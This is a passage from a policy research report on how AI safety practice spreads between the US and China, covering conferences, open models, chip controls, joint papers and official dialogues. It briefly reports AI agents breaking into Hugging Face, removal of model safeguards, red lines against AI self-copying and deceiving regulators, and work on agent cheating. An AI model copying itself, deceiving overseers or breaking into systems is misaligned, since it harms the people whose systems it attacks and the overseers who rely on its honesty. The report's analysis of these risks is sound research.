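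Conferences in China could still bring researchers from the two countries together. They could save Chinese researchers the trouble of getting visas and introduce American visitors to people who rarely travel. But many Americans may hesitate to go. Mengye Ren, communications chair of NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". If few Americans attended, the new conferences would mainly help spread practices within China that someone had already brought there.

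### The cost of a lost year

Two reversed exclusions in seven years do not establish that conference access is getting worse. Reporters cover disputes and rarely write about the many conferences that accept Chinese papers without trouble. Detecting a trend would require annual figures from organisers, such as visa cancellations and attendance by country.

The diffusion model does show when a temporary break would matter most. Suppose that a dispute stopped all contact for the first year, after which contact resumed at the level it would otherwise have reached. The break would lower the logit of the final share by

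(k/δ)·(1 − e^(−δ))

In the earlier example, 10 per cent of developers use a practice at the start and k is 0.5. If contact decays slowly, with δ at 0.1, the lost year reduces the final share from 94 to 91 per cent. If δ is 0.3, the share falls from 37 to 28 per cent, because there is less contact in later years to make up for the loss. A boycott of one conference would reduce the final share much less, since researchers could still meet elsewhere, write to each other and visit each other's laboratories.

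## Use of each other's models, code and chips

A researcher who misses a conference can still download, run and build on a model from the other country. If researchers do this more often while writing fewer papers together, shared tools may be replacing contact between people. In the diffusion model, shared tools mainly support p, the spread of practices without contact.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) estimates that the share of newly adapted open models based on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. These figures are worldwide and include Chinese developers adapting Chinese models, so they don't measure how much each country uses the other's models.

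### Copying code around American policy events

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined whether China turned to open AI as the United States tightened its controls. They used Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, AI preprints, evidence of which preprints have company authors, and the text of US patents.

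On GitHub, a developer can "fork" a project's repository, copying its files and their history into the developer's own account. The team counted weekly forks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared each week's average number of forks per repository with the average in the week before the event. Across the four events, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the series associated with China (one extra fork for every 7 repositories) and by 0.012 in the series associated with the United States (one for every 83).

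The team labelled forks "China-associated" by inferring the developer's country from the hour when the copy was made, regardless of where the project came from. It counted forks stamped from hour 0 to hour 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. If the stamps are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public data, the Chinese series includes the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. Because the Chinese series covers 18 of the 24 hours, it would rise three times as much as the American one if forks were spread evenly over the day and grew by the same percentage everywhere. It actually rose about 12 times as much, so the uneven split doesn't explain all of the difference, but the comparison between the two countries is unreliable.

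Even if the developers' countries were identified correctly, the pattern would not prove that the controls caused the rise in Chinese forking. Six of the seven days before the October 2022 controls fell in China's National Day holiday, so Chinese developers would probably have forked more in the following weeks anyway. New models also attract developers. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out two weeks after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released its V3 model in the fourth week after the December 2024 controls. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American research and chip factories, so a rise after it would not show that Chinese developers were reacting to a loss of chips.

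Jin and colleagues partly deal with these problems by also comparing language-model repositories with other software. A holiday should reduce forking of both, but a new model would mostly affect forking of the language-model repositories. They found the largest response around controls that directly limited computing power, which supports their explanation, though they describe the results only as consistent with it. A stronger test would compare Chinese developers who relied on the restricted chips with similar developers who did not.

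Chinese support for open software predates the chip controls. The team traces it to a 2015 strategy called "Internet Plus" and to the five-year plan that began in 2021. Companies also had commercial reasons to release open models, which can win users quickly. The controls may have strengthened an existing trend.

The team found a similar change in research topics. After October 2022, Chinese researchers gained on Americans in the number of preprints about doing more with limited computing power, for example by compressing models. But the team counted papers rather than measuring their share of each country's output, and Chinese AI research was growing overall. This change could therefore have happened without Chinese researchers becoming more interested in efficiency.

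The forked projects could come from either country. A Chinese developer worried about losing access to American technology might copy American code while it is still available. In that case, a restriction would increase the use of shared tools, at least for a time.

### Who uses whose models

Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for five families of open models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Companies in each country mentioned models from their own country somewhat more often.

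Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, found a much larger difference by reading further into the papers. His software searched the full text of 21 million articles, separated models that researchers had used from those they only mentioned, and found 157,446 articles that used language models. The table gives his estimates for the first half of 2026, adjusted for date and field, for papers that relied on a single model family. The last row is what remains after the first two.

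| Type of model | Papers with a Chinese affiliation | Papers with no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Proprietary | 47.9% | 72.3% |

The two results are compatible if many of the papers Jin and colleagues counted were comparing models. Researchers who test several model families tend to include all the well-known ones. Dunivin found Qwen in 62 per cent of such comparison papers from 2026 and OpenAI's GPT models in 65 per cent. Researchers who need only one family are freer to choose a model they already know. Dunivin's second group also covers every country outside China, so American researchers may differ from its average.

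Dunivin could establish an author's country for only 77 per cent of the single-family papers, and for a smaller share of those that used open-weight models. His estimates are still better evidence of actual use than model names in abstracts. They show that researchers in China strongly prefer Chinese models, and that these models' share elsewhere has grown from only 0.3 per cent in 2023.

Among papers from outside China whose first or last author had a Chinese name, 15.4 per cent used Chinese open-weight models, a higher share than among papers with no link to China. These authors may have heard about the models from friends or former classmates, or may have needed a model that works well in Chinese. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. If personal ties matter, losing them could also slow the spread of tools.

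In American patents, by contrast, Jin and colleagues found frequent references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They suggest that legal review and concern about political exposure discourage companies from naming Chinese models. Timing could explain part of the gap, since Llama had been available since February 2023, while DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most applications filed when R1 came out would not have become public until July 2026.

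American companies use Chinese models in their products. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. The absence of Chinese models from patents is therefore poor evidence that American companies avoid them.

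### Whose science Chinese patents use

Chinese inventors may need American research less than they once did. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, tested this with all 6.7 million invention patents that Chinese applicants filed in China. Citations in Chinese patents are incomplete and skewed towards papers in Chinese, so the researchers matched phrases instead.

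The researchers searched machine translations of each patent's title and abstract for phrases from a dictionary of 27 million scientific terms. They found every paper whose title or abstract had used the same phrase at least a year earlier. If 200 papers contained a phrase, each link to a paper counted for 1/200. If 60 of those papers had a last author working in China and 20 had one working in the United States, the phrase would add 0.3 to China's total and 0.1 to America's. They added up these fractions for each year.

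| Measure | China, 2000 | China, 2025 | United States, 2000 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers containing the phrases | 1% | 26% | 32% | 17% |
| The same, for critical technologies | 2% | 24% | 31% | 18% |
| First use of phrases up to ten years old | 7% | 46% | 21% | 12% |
| First use of older phrases | Similar to 2025 | 3% | Similar to 2025 | 41% |

On the main measure, China passed the United States in 2021, and by 2025 it was also ahead in AI. The result held for papers in high-impact journals and for patents from each of 14 leading companies and universities. Chen and Esposito also checked whether translation had favoured Chinese papers. For inventions that applicants had also patented in the United States, China's share was 23 per cent based on the translated Chinese text and 21 per cent based on the English filing.

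The main measure partly reflects how much each country publishes. For example, researchers at American and British companies developed "reinforcement learning from human feedback", but if Chinese groups later wrote most of the papers about it, the measure would treat its mention in a Chinese patent as mostly Chinese. China's 26 per cent is close to its 27 per cent share of the world's scientific papers in 2024. However, many of the matched papers come from years when China published less, so the similarity does not mean that Chinese patents have no particular connection with Chinese research. China's share was also higher for more specific combinations of phrases. For combinations of four or more, it was 41 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the United States.

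The figures on first use depend less on how many papers a country publishes, though a country that publishes more will also coin more phrases. They suggest that Chinese inventors still build on many older American ideas but get most of their newer ideas from elsewhere, increasingly from China itself. American limits on scientific contact would therefore probably prevent fewer Chinese inventions now than in 2000.

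Shared phrases do not show where an inventor learned an idea. A researcher may learn an idea as a doctoral student in California and later use it in a Chinese paper, and a patent that shares phrases with that paper would still be linked to China. Shared phrases also do not measure dependence on equipment, because an abstract about a new training method may not mention the American chips used to test it.

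The method is also weaker for AI than for most fields. It includes only journals with an impact factor (a score based on citations), which leaves out most conference papers. Its collection of papers dates from January 2024, so it could not match patents filed in 2025 to the newest research. Companies also have no reason to patent a decision to delay an unsafe model. Chen and Esposito's results are therefore better evidence about Chinese inventiveness than about the sources of safety practice.

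### How chip controls affect research

American chip rules can separate US and Chinese research even though they do not cover papers. Most researchers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the arithmetic to routines made for a particular brand of chip. Nvidia provides the routines for its chips through its CUDA platform. A laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips needs different routines and must rewrite any code that uses CUDA directly.

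Even a correct rewrite can change the results, because chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but do billions of additions, often in different orders. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one a language model produces, and that may change the rest of the answer.

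The same model could therefore refuse a dangerous request on one chip and answer it on another. Such differences should mostly average out over thousands of test questions. They matter more to safety teams looking for rare failures, because a team in one country might be unable to reproduce a failure found in the other.

The split is only partial so far. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 with Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market that complied with the early controls. Because the H800 belongs to the same generation as Nvidia's unrestricted chips, American researchers could run much of the resulting code without rewriting it.

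DeepSeek is now working more closely with Huawei. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), a repost that relays a report in The Information, describes Huawei engineers working in DeepSeek's offices and considering DeepSeek's suggestions when they design chips. Both companies use TileLang, an open-source programming language, as an alternative to CUDA. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published the code for a version of TileLang for Ascend chips, along with Ascend versions of two of its own code libraries.

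American researchers can read code written for Huawei's Ascend chips and may learn from it, but they need the chips to run it as written. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips without permission could break American export rules. An American university might therefore be unable to repeat a Chinese experiment on the original hardware.

Chip shortages also limit what Chinese groups can test. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when a data centre lets Chinese companies use computing power equal to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A group renting a few dozen chips to test an existing model should stay well below this limit, but a group training several large models to compare safety methods might not.

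### Access to model services and code sites

Researchers can keep using a model they have downloaded, but the developer of a closed model can cut off their access. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, but these blocks are far from complete. Dunivin estimates that among papers with a Chinese affiliation that used only one model family, nearly half relied on proprietary models. Some of those models were Chinese, and some of the papers had foreign co-authors, but GPT was the most common family in his data.

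A US Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026 required licences before Anthropic could make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. This cut off access to both models outside the United States. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, so a foreign group using it for an experiment would have had to stop for almost three weeks. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The measure applied to all foreign countries, not only China, and gave researchers everywhere a reason to prefer models they could download and keep using.

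American developers are also trying to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to such attempts by preventing users from editing the history of a conversation. Safety researchers sometimes edit a conversation to see how a model reacts, so this restriction can also make outside testing harder.

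Code sites have stayed more open. GitHub has generally remained available in mainland China. Users there have needed a VPN since 2023 to reach Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, but mirror sites and Alibaba's ModelScope offer many of the same files. These alternatives preserve access to published work but do less to keep people in contact, because a Chinese developer who downloads a model from a mirror may never see the discussion of its faults on the original page.

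### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered US federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, but it did not publish the order until October. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models, but it does not ban private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. It is unclear whether CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, needs one to keep evaluating DeepSeek's models.

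In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen went further and recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If the ban covered research contracts, American laboratories would have to leave Qwen out of that work, although most researchers who compare language models now include it.

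The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) base their argument partly on how hard it is to trace a model. A company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. This is a better argument for recording which models a product contains than for banning all Chinese models. The committees also found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones.

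Officials have also considered less direct measures. Reuters reported in November that the administration was discussing a requirement for American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, earlier proposals included sanctions on Chinese developers and legal liability for American companies that host their models. None of these measures was in force by late November, but political pressure may affect companies even without a ban. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

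China might also limit what it shares. Its October 2026 proposal would require licences to export the core technology of models that used at least 10^26 operations in training, contain at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and only four had passed the second. The Commerce Ministry says new open-source work could get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If officials kept to this, the rule would mostly add paperwork, though the need to register would also give them a chance to delay a release.

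Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so neither government can easily withdraw models that are already public. New restrictions would therefore reduce sharing gradually, as the available models became outdated.

### What a downloaded model leaves out

A downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour, so one trained to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent will normally refuse them on any user's machine. Some of the results of safety work can therefore cross the border without anyone meeting. But the House committees warn that users could remove the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, for a few thousand dollars in computing costs.

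Ordinary adaptation can also change how a model behaves. In one part of their study, Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 open models, including 1,792 that other people had adapted. The best of these adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the team did not test their safety. A developer who adapts a model for customer service cannot assume that the original safety results still apply, and needs to test its safety again.

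The model files do not include instructions for doing that. Dunivin and ChinaTalk both note that developers often withhold the training code as well as the data. The weights also do not record which questions the testers asked, which earlier versions failed, what score would have stopped the release or who could have stopped it. A user can discover some of the model's weaknesses by running new tests, but cannot infer the developer's risk threshold from the model's refusals.

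Developers can also publish their test code and risk thresholds, but these would leave out some of the judgement that Collins's work suggests people learn from colleagues. For example, if a model gives dangerous help in 3 of 1,000 attempts, testers have to decide whether those answers would really help an attacker, whether a more skilled tester would have got more, and whether to delay the release.

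## Joint work on AI safety

Testers could learn some of this judgement by doing safety research with colleagues from the other country. American and Chinese researchers write safety papers together and meet at a few regular dialogues. Since September 2026 the two governments have also had an official AI dialogue.

### Joint safety papers

Bucknall and colleagues rank China as the United States' largest foreign partner in AI safety since 2017, based on the percentage of American safety papers that also had authors in each foreign country. Their data come from ETO's Country Activity Tracker, and they do not explain how ETO decided which papers concern safety. China could be the largest partner under one definition but not another, since a broad definition might include work on why image-recognition programs fail in fog, while a narrow one might cover only deception and dangerous capabilities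 in large models.

A paper with authors in Boston, Beijing and London counts once for China and once for Britain. Suppose that of 100 American papers, 10 have Chinese co-authors, 8 have British ones, and 4 have both. The two percentages add up to 18, but only 14 papers have a foreign co-author. Adding up the countries therefore overstates foreign collaboration, which strengthens the finding that most American safety papers have no foreign author.

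China's first place says less about how close the ties are, because it may partly reflect how many papers China publishes.

The series stops in 2022 because the team left out incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. OpenAI published the first version of its risk thresholds only in 2023, so the count predates much of the safety practice that the convergence argument is about. Joint AI papers in general have since become a smaller share of the total, but the number of joint safety papers may have grown, as interest in safety rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

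### Which topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which cooperation on safety could do harm, and rate each for four areas of research:

| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Gives a rival an advantage | Reveals other secrets | Lets a partner cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
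| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements, and each covers a wide range of projects. Two examples show how the test works.

A shared definition of an "AI incident" is a fairly safe topic for joint work. Researchers from both countries could agree, for example, that the term includes an AI agent breaking into a computer system without permission, and list the facts that a report should contain. This would not make any model more capable, and it would give neither side an advantage, since both already know what a break-in is. The definition would reveal no secrets, and nobody would need access to the other side's systems. A report of a real incident might expose a weakness in a company's defences,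 so the standard form would have to leave out some technical details. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to promote their own interests.

A joint test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much riskier. A developer could use the scores to guide training towards a dangerous capability. The techniques testers use to get the best possible performance out of a model can also be useful elsewhere. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Testers also need to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult so that they can mark the answers, and a shared marking guide would reveal those steps. A partner with special access to the model might also tamper with it.

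Early prototypes suggest that a secure computing environment could keep the test questions private. This would reduce the risk, but the partner would also learn less. For example, a Chinese team that received only a score would not find out how the American testers had judged a borderline answer.

Other evaluations are much safer to share. Checking a model for false or biased answers requires no knowledge of weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that international cooperation could be especially useful for multilingual testing, which requires people who speak each language.

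The team did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know, but for the same reason each side would learn the least from them. Tests for dangerous capabilities depend more on unpublished know-how, so both sides would learn more by working on them together but would also reveal more. Choosing only safe topics therefore limits how much cooperation can raise *k* in the diffusion model.

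### Topics on which the two countries agree

Even a safe topic is of little use for a dialogue unless both sides care about it. Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents and found strong or moderate agreement on the need for transparency and reliability, on involving many groups in governance, and on using AI to improve safety. For example, the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, treats transparency to users as a foundation of accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models.

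Transparency to users is a good subject for joint work because both countries already ask for it, and they can agree on what to tell users without revealing how a model works. Joint work on reliability is harder because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, including to an army.

The American side of this agreement may have weakened since the team collected its documents in April 2024. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had supplied many of the relevant American passages. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that much of American policy has continued, including a willingness to talk to China, but they acknowledge that the new administration avoids the word "safety".

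### Meetings and reports

Scientists and former officials from the two countries also meet in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues. The most detailed recent list of these is in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations. The table combines this list with Bucknall's account of the International AI Safety Report.

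| Channel | Dates | Participants | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Twelve rounds since October 2019 | Nearly 40 experts from the two countries | A glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five meetings since October 2023 | Senior AI scientists from China and the West | Joint statements, including one on "red lines" in March 2024 |
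| International AI Safety Report | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Experts from many countries; 30 countries, including the US and China, took part in the interim report | A review of the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses |
| Singapore Consensus | Conference in April 2025, paper in June 2025 | 88 signatories from 11 countries | A list of priorities for safety research |

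The International Dialogues come closest to safety practice. At their second meeting, in Beijing, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems, including bans on copying themselves without human approval, helping develop weapons and deceiving regulators. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, both attended.

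A red line tells developers what to test for, but not how. To find out whether a model can copy itself, for example, a company has to decide which computers and passwords to give it, and how much help and how many attempts to allow. So two companies could endorse the same statement but run tests of very different difficulty.

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus have their influence mostly as public documents, which any developer can read. Writing them also required experts to settle disagreements, which may have taught those experts things that the final texts leave out. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, which has a narrower purpose, sets American and Chinese definitions side by side so that people in the two countries can tell when they are using the same word differently. China Focus points out that no regular procedure passes the glossary's definitions on to NIST.

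These four channels depend on an overlapping group of people, so they are not independent of one another. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, is the first author of the Singapore Consensus and helped write the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Saad Siddiqui, who co-led both that paper and the comparison of documents, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues. Some leading researchers on cooperation therefore also have a professional interest in it, which is a reason to check their judgements about risk but does not make those judgements wrong.

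Government testing institutes work together more closely, but China is not part of their international network. Several members ran a joint pilot test in 2024, and the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. Staff who run the same test on the same model can compare their methods directly, but none of the four channels in the table regularly includes such joint testing.

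### The official dialogue

The two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Chinese officials call it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The two governments had already talked about AI in Geneva in 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

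During Xi's state visit later in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Beijing still calls it an AI dialogue.

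When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This Chinese account does not mention progress on the incident channel. By 21 November the two sides had confirmed the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, three days before the scheduled date.

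In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But China may have other priorities for the official talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposes three topics: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give China and other countries a bigger part in the discussion. It does not mention exchanging test methods. Abiri argues that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system.

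The United States and China have at least agreed to discuss AI incidents, one of the safer topics under Bucknall's test, but the channel for doing so still needs rules. Investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

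Triolo's first step could change what developers do even if American and Chinese engineers never met, because a legal duty to report gives companies a motive that contact between scientists can't. In the diffusion model, such a duty could raise the limit on S for reporting. It would do little for testing, because a company can report a break-in by its AI agent without knowing how to predict the next one.

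Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it has senior leaders but is also exposed to trade disputes. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to better relations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks even the incident channel may be close to the most that the two governments can agree on now.

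### Whether research cooperation grew

China Focus claims that joint research on AI governance intensified after Trump returned to office, while official cooperation collapsed. Li argues that this happened because the research did not depend on governments. Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, so it could continue when relations were bad. Official climate talks, by contrast, depended on leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term.

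The essay gives good evidence that cooperation survived, but much weaker evidence that it grew. The International Dialogues met three times in the 15 months before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and only twice in at least the next 14 months. These numbers are too small to show a decline, but they don't show growth. The Singapore conference was new, and so was a March 2026 workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai, where the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared rules for advanced AI. The essay also cites a new Chinese safety research network, but all its founders were Chinese institutions, so it is not joint research. A better test would count meetings, participants and joint publications for each year before and after 2025.

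The other half of Li's claim has become less accurate. Li predicted there might be no official framework for AI cooperation under this administration, but the two governments agreed on one in September 2026. Research cooperation may have helped bring this about, since some scientists in the dialogues also advise their governments. But the timing fits other causes equally well. AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the Hugging Face site that summer, which gave both governments an obvious reason to talk about incidents.

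Private funding also protects a dialogue from only some kinds of pressure, and participants are still subject to visa and travel rules. Li acknowledges that Western researchers may not know whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the state's position, because many Chinese institutes in this field are close to the government. This uncertainty could make participants less frank about failed tests or weak safeguards, which are among the most useful things they could learn about from each other.

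Li also argues that the professional network around Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI would keep cooperation going if any single channel closed. But of the five people whose careers the essay traces, only Brian Tse, founder of Beijing-based Concordia AI, moved to a Chinese organisation. The network may be dense in Britain and the United States but depend on very few people for its link to China.

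### What a few senior scientists can pass on

Senior scientists can draw attention to a risk in a way that hundreds of ordinary co-authors can't. If Yao and Bengio both warn that a model might deceive its testers, students and officials in both countries are likely to take notice. Senior scientists can also make an alarming result more credible, as the visits between Moscow and Glasgow did for the sapphire measurements. This helps with the third step of the convergence argument, in which colleagues come to expect a method.

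Passing on the method takes much more time. If 40 people meet for two eight-hour days and speak one at a time, each speaks for 24 minutes on average, including introductions and disagreements over the final statement. Two students writing a joint paper may talk every week for months and look at the same failed experiments. Researchers in the two countries write thousands of joint AI papers a year, so even a large increase in the number of dialogues would replace only a small part of that contact.

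The people at the dialogues also don't usually run the tests themselves. The head of a laboratory may know that a result is reliable without remembering which settings made the test work. The physicists in Collins's sapphire case, by contrast, had made the measurements themselves and worked in each other's laboratories.

Governments have arranged this kind of contact before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet specialists took instruments to each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. AI testers from the two countries could try something similar by checking the same open-weight model for false answers in English and Chinese. Since the model would already be public and the questions harmless, they could discuss every borderline answer without revealing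 anything sensitive.

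## Safety practice at Chinese developers

Chinese developers now use many of the same safeguards as American ones against everyday harms, but they publish far less about catastrophic risks. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The index covers nine leading companies, three of them Chinese, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

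Its researchers looked for published tests of whether each company's flagship model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, do AI research by itself, or deceive and manipulate people. They found none for DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models look for vulnerabilities in real software. But it reported the score as a measure of capability and did not assess the risk.

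### What six developers have published

In the table, "not found" means that the institute's researchers looked and found nothing, and "not assessed" means that the index did not cover the developer. Neither means that the developer skipped these tests. The table has no "not done" entries because no developer in it is known to have said that it skipped them.

| Developer | Published safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Stated risk thresholds | Outside testing | Latest known step |
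|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025, February 2026 | July 2025, February 2026 | July 2025, revised July 2026 | Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests, July 2025 | Second version of its risk framework, July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Details not found, June 2026 | Not found, June 2026 | No company framework, June 2026 | Security partners, August 2026 | Co-wrote a framework for open-weight models, November 2026 |
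| Alibaba | Some results on misaligned behaviour, June 2026 | Not found, June 2026 | No company framework, June 2026 | Little or none found, June 2026 | Safety teams for the models and the company, June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Peer-reviewed paper on R1, September 2025 | Not found, June 2026 | No company framework, June 2026 | US government, after release | Work on cheating by AI agents, October 2026 |
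| Moonshot AI | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Limits on cyber offence, October 2026 |
| ByteDance | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | New safety department, October 2026 |

The October entries come from *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter published by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI also helped write two of the frameworks in the table, so it is partly reporting on its own projects.

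A developer may have done safety work that the researchers could not find. The index records that Z.ai, for example, released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations. The company therefore seems to have run some evaluations, but the researchers could not find out what they covered.

A panel of seven experts then graded the companies on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. Comparing their grades with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gives some idea of the recent trend.

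| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Current harms, 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D− | F |
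| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba are only slightly behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta and xAI, on current harms, which include harmful answers, privacy and watermarking. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment.

The gap between the average overall grades of American and Chinese developers grew from 0.83 to 1.04 points over these seven months. The Chinese average fell from 1.04 to 0.74 and the American average from 1.87 to 1.78. This is only weak evidence that Chinese practice got worse, because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. The institute also collected its evidence before Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 that August.

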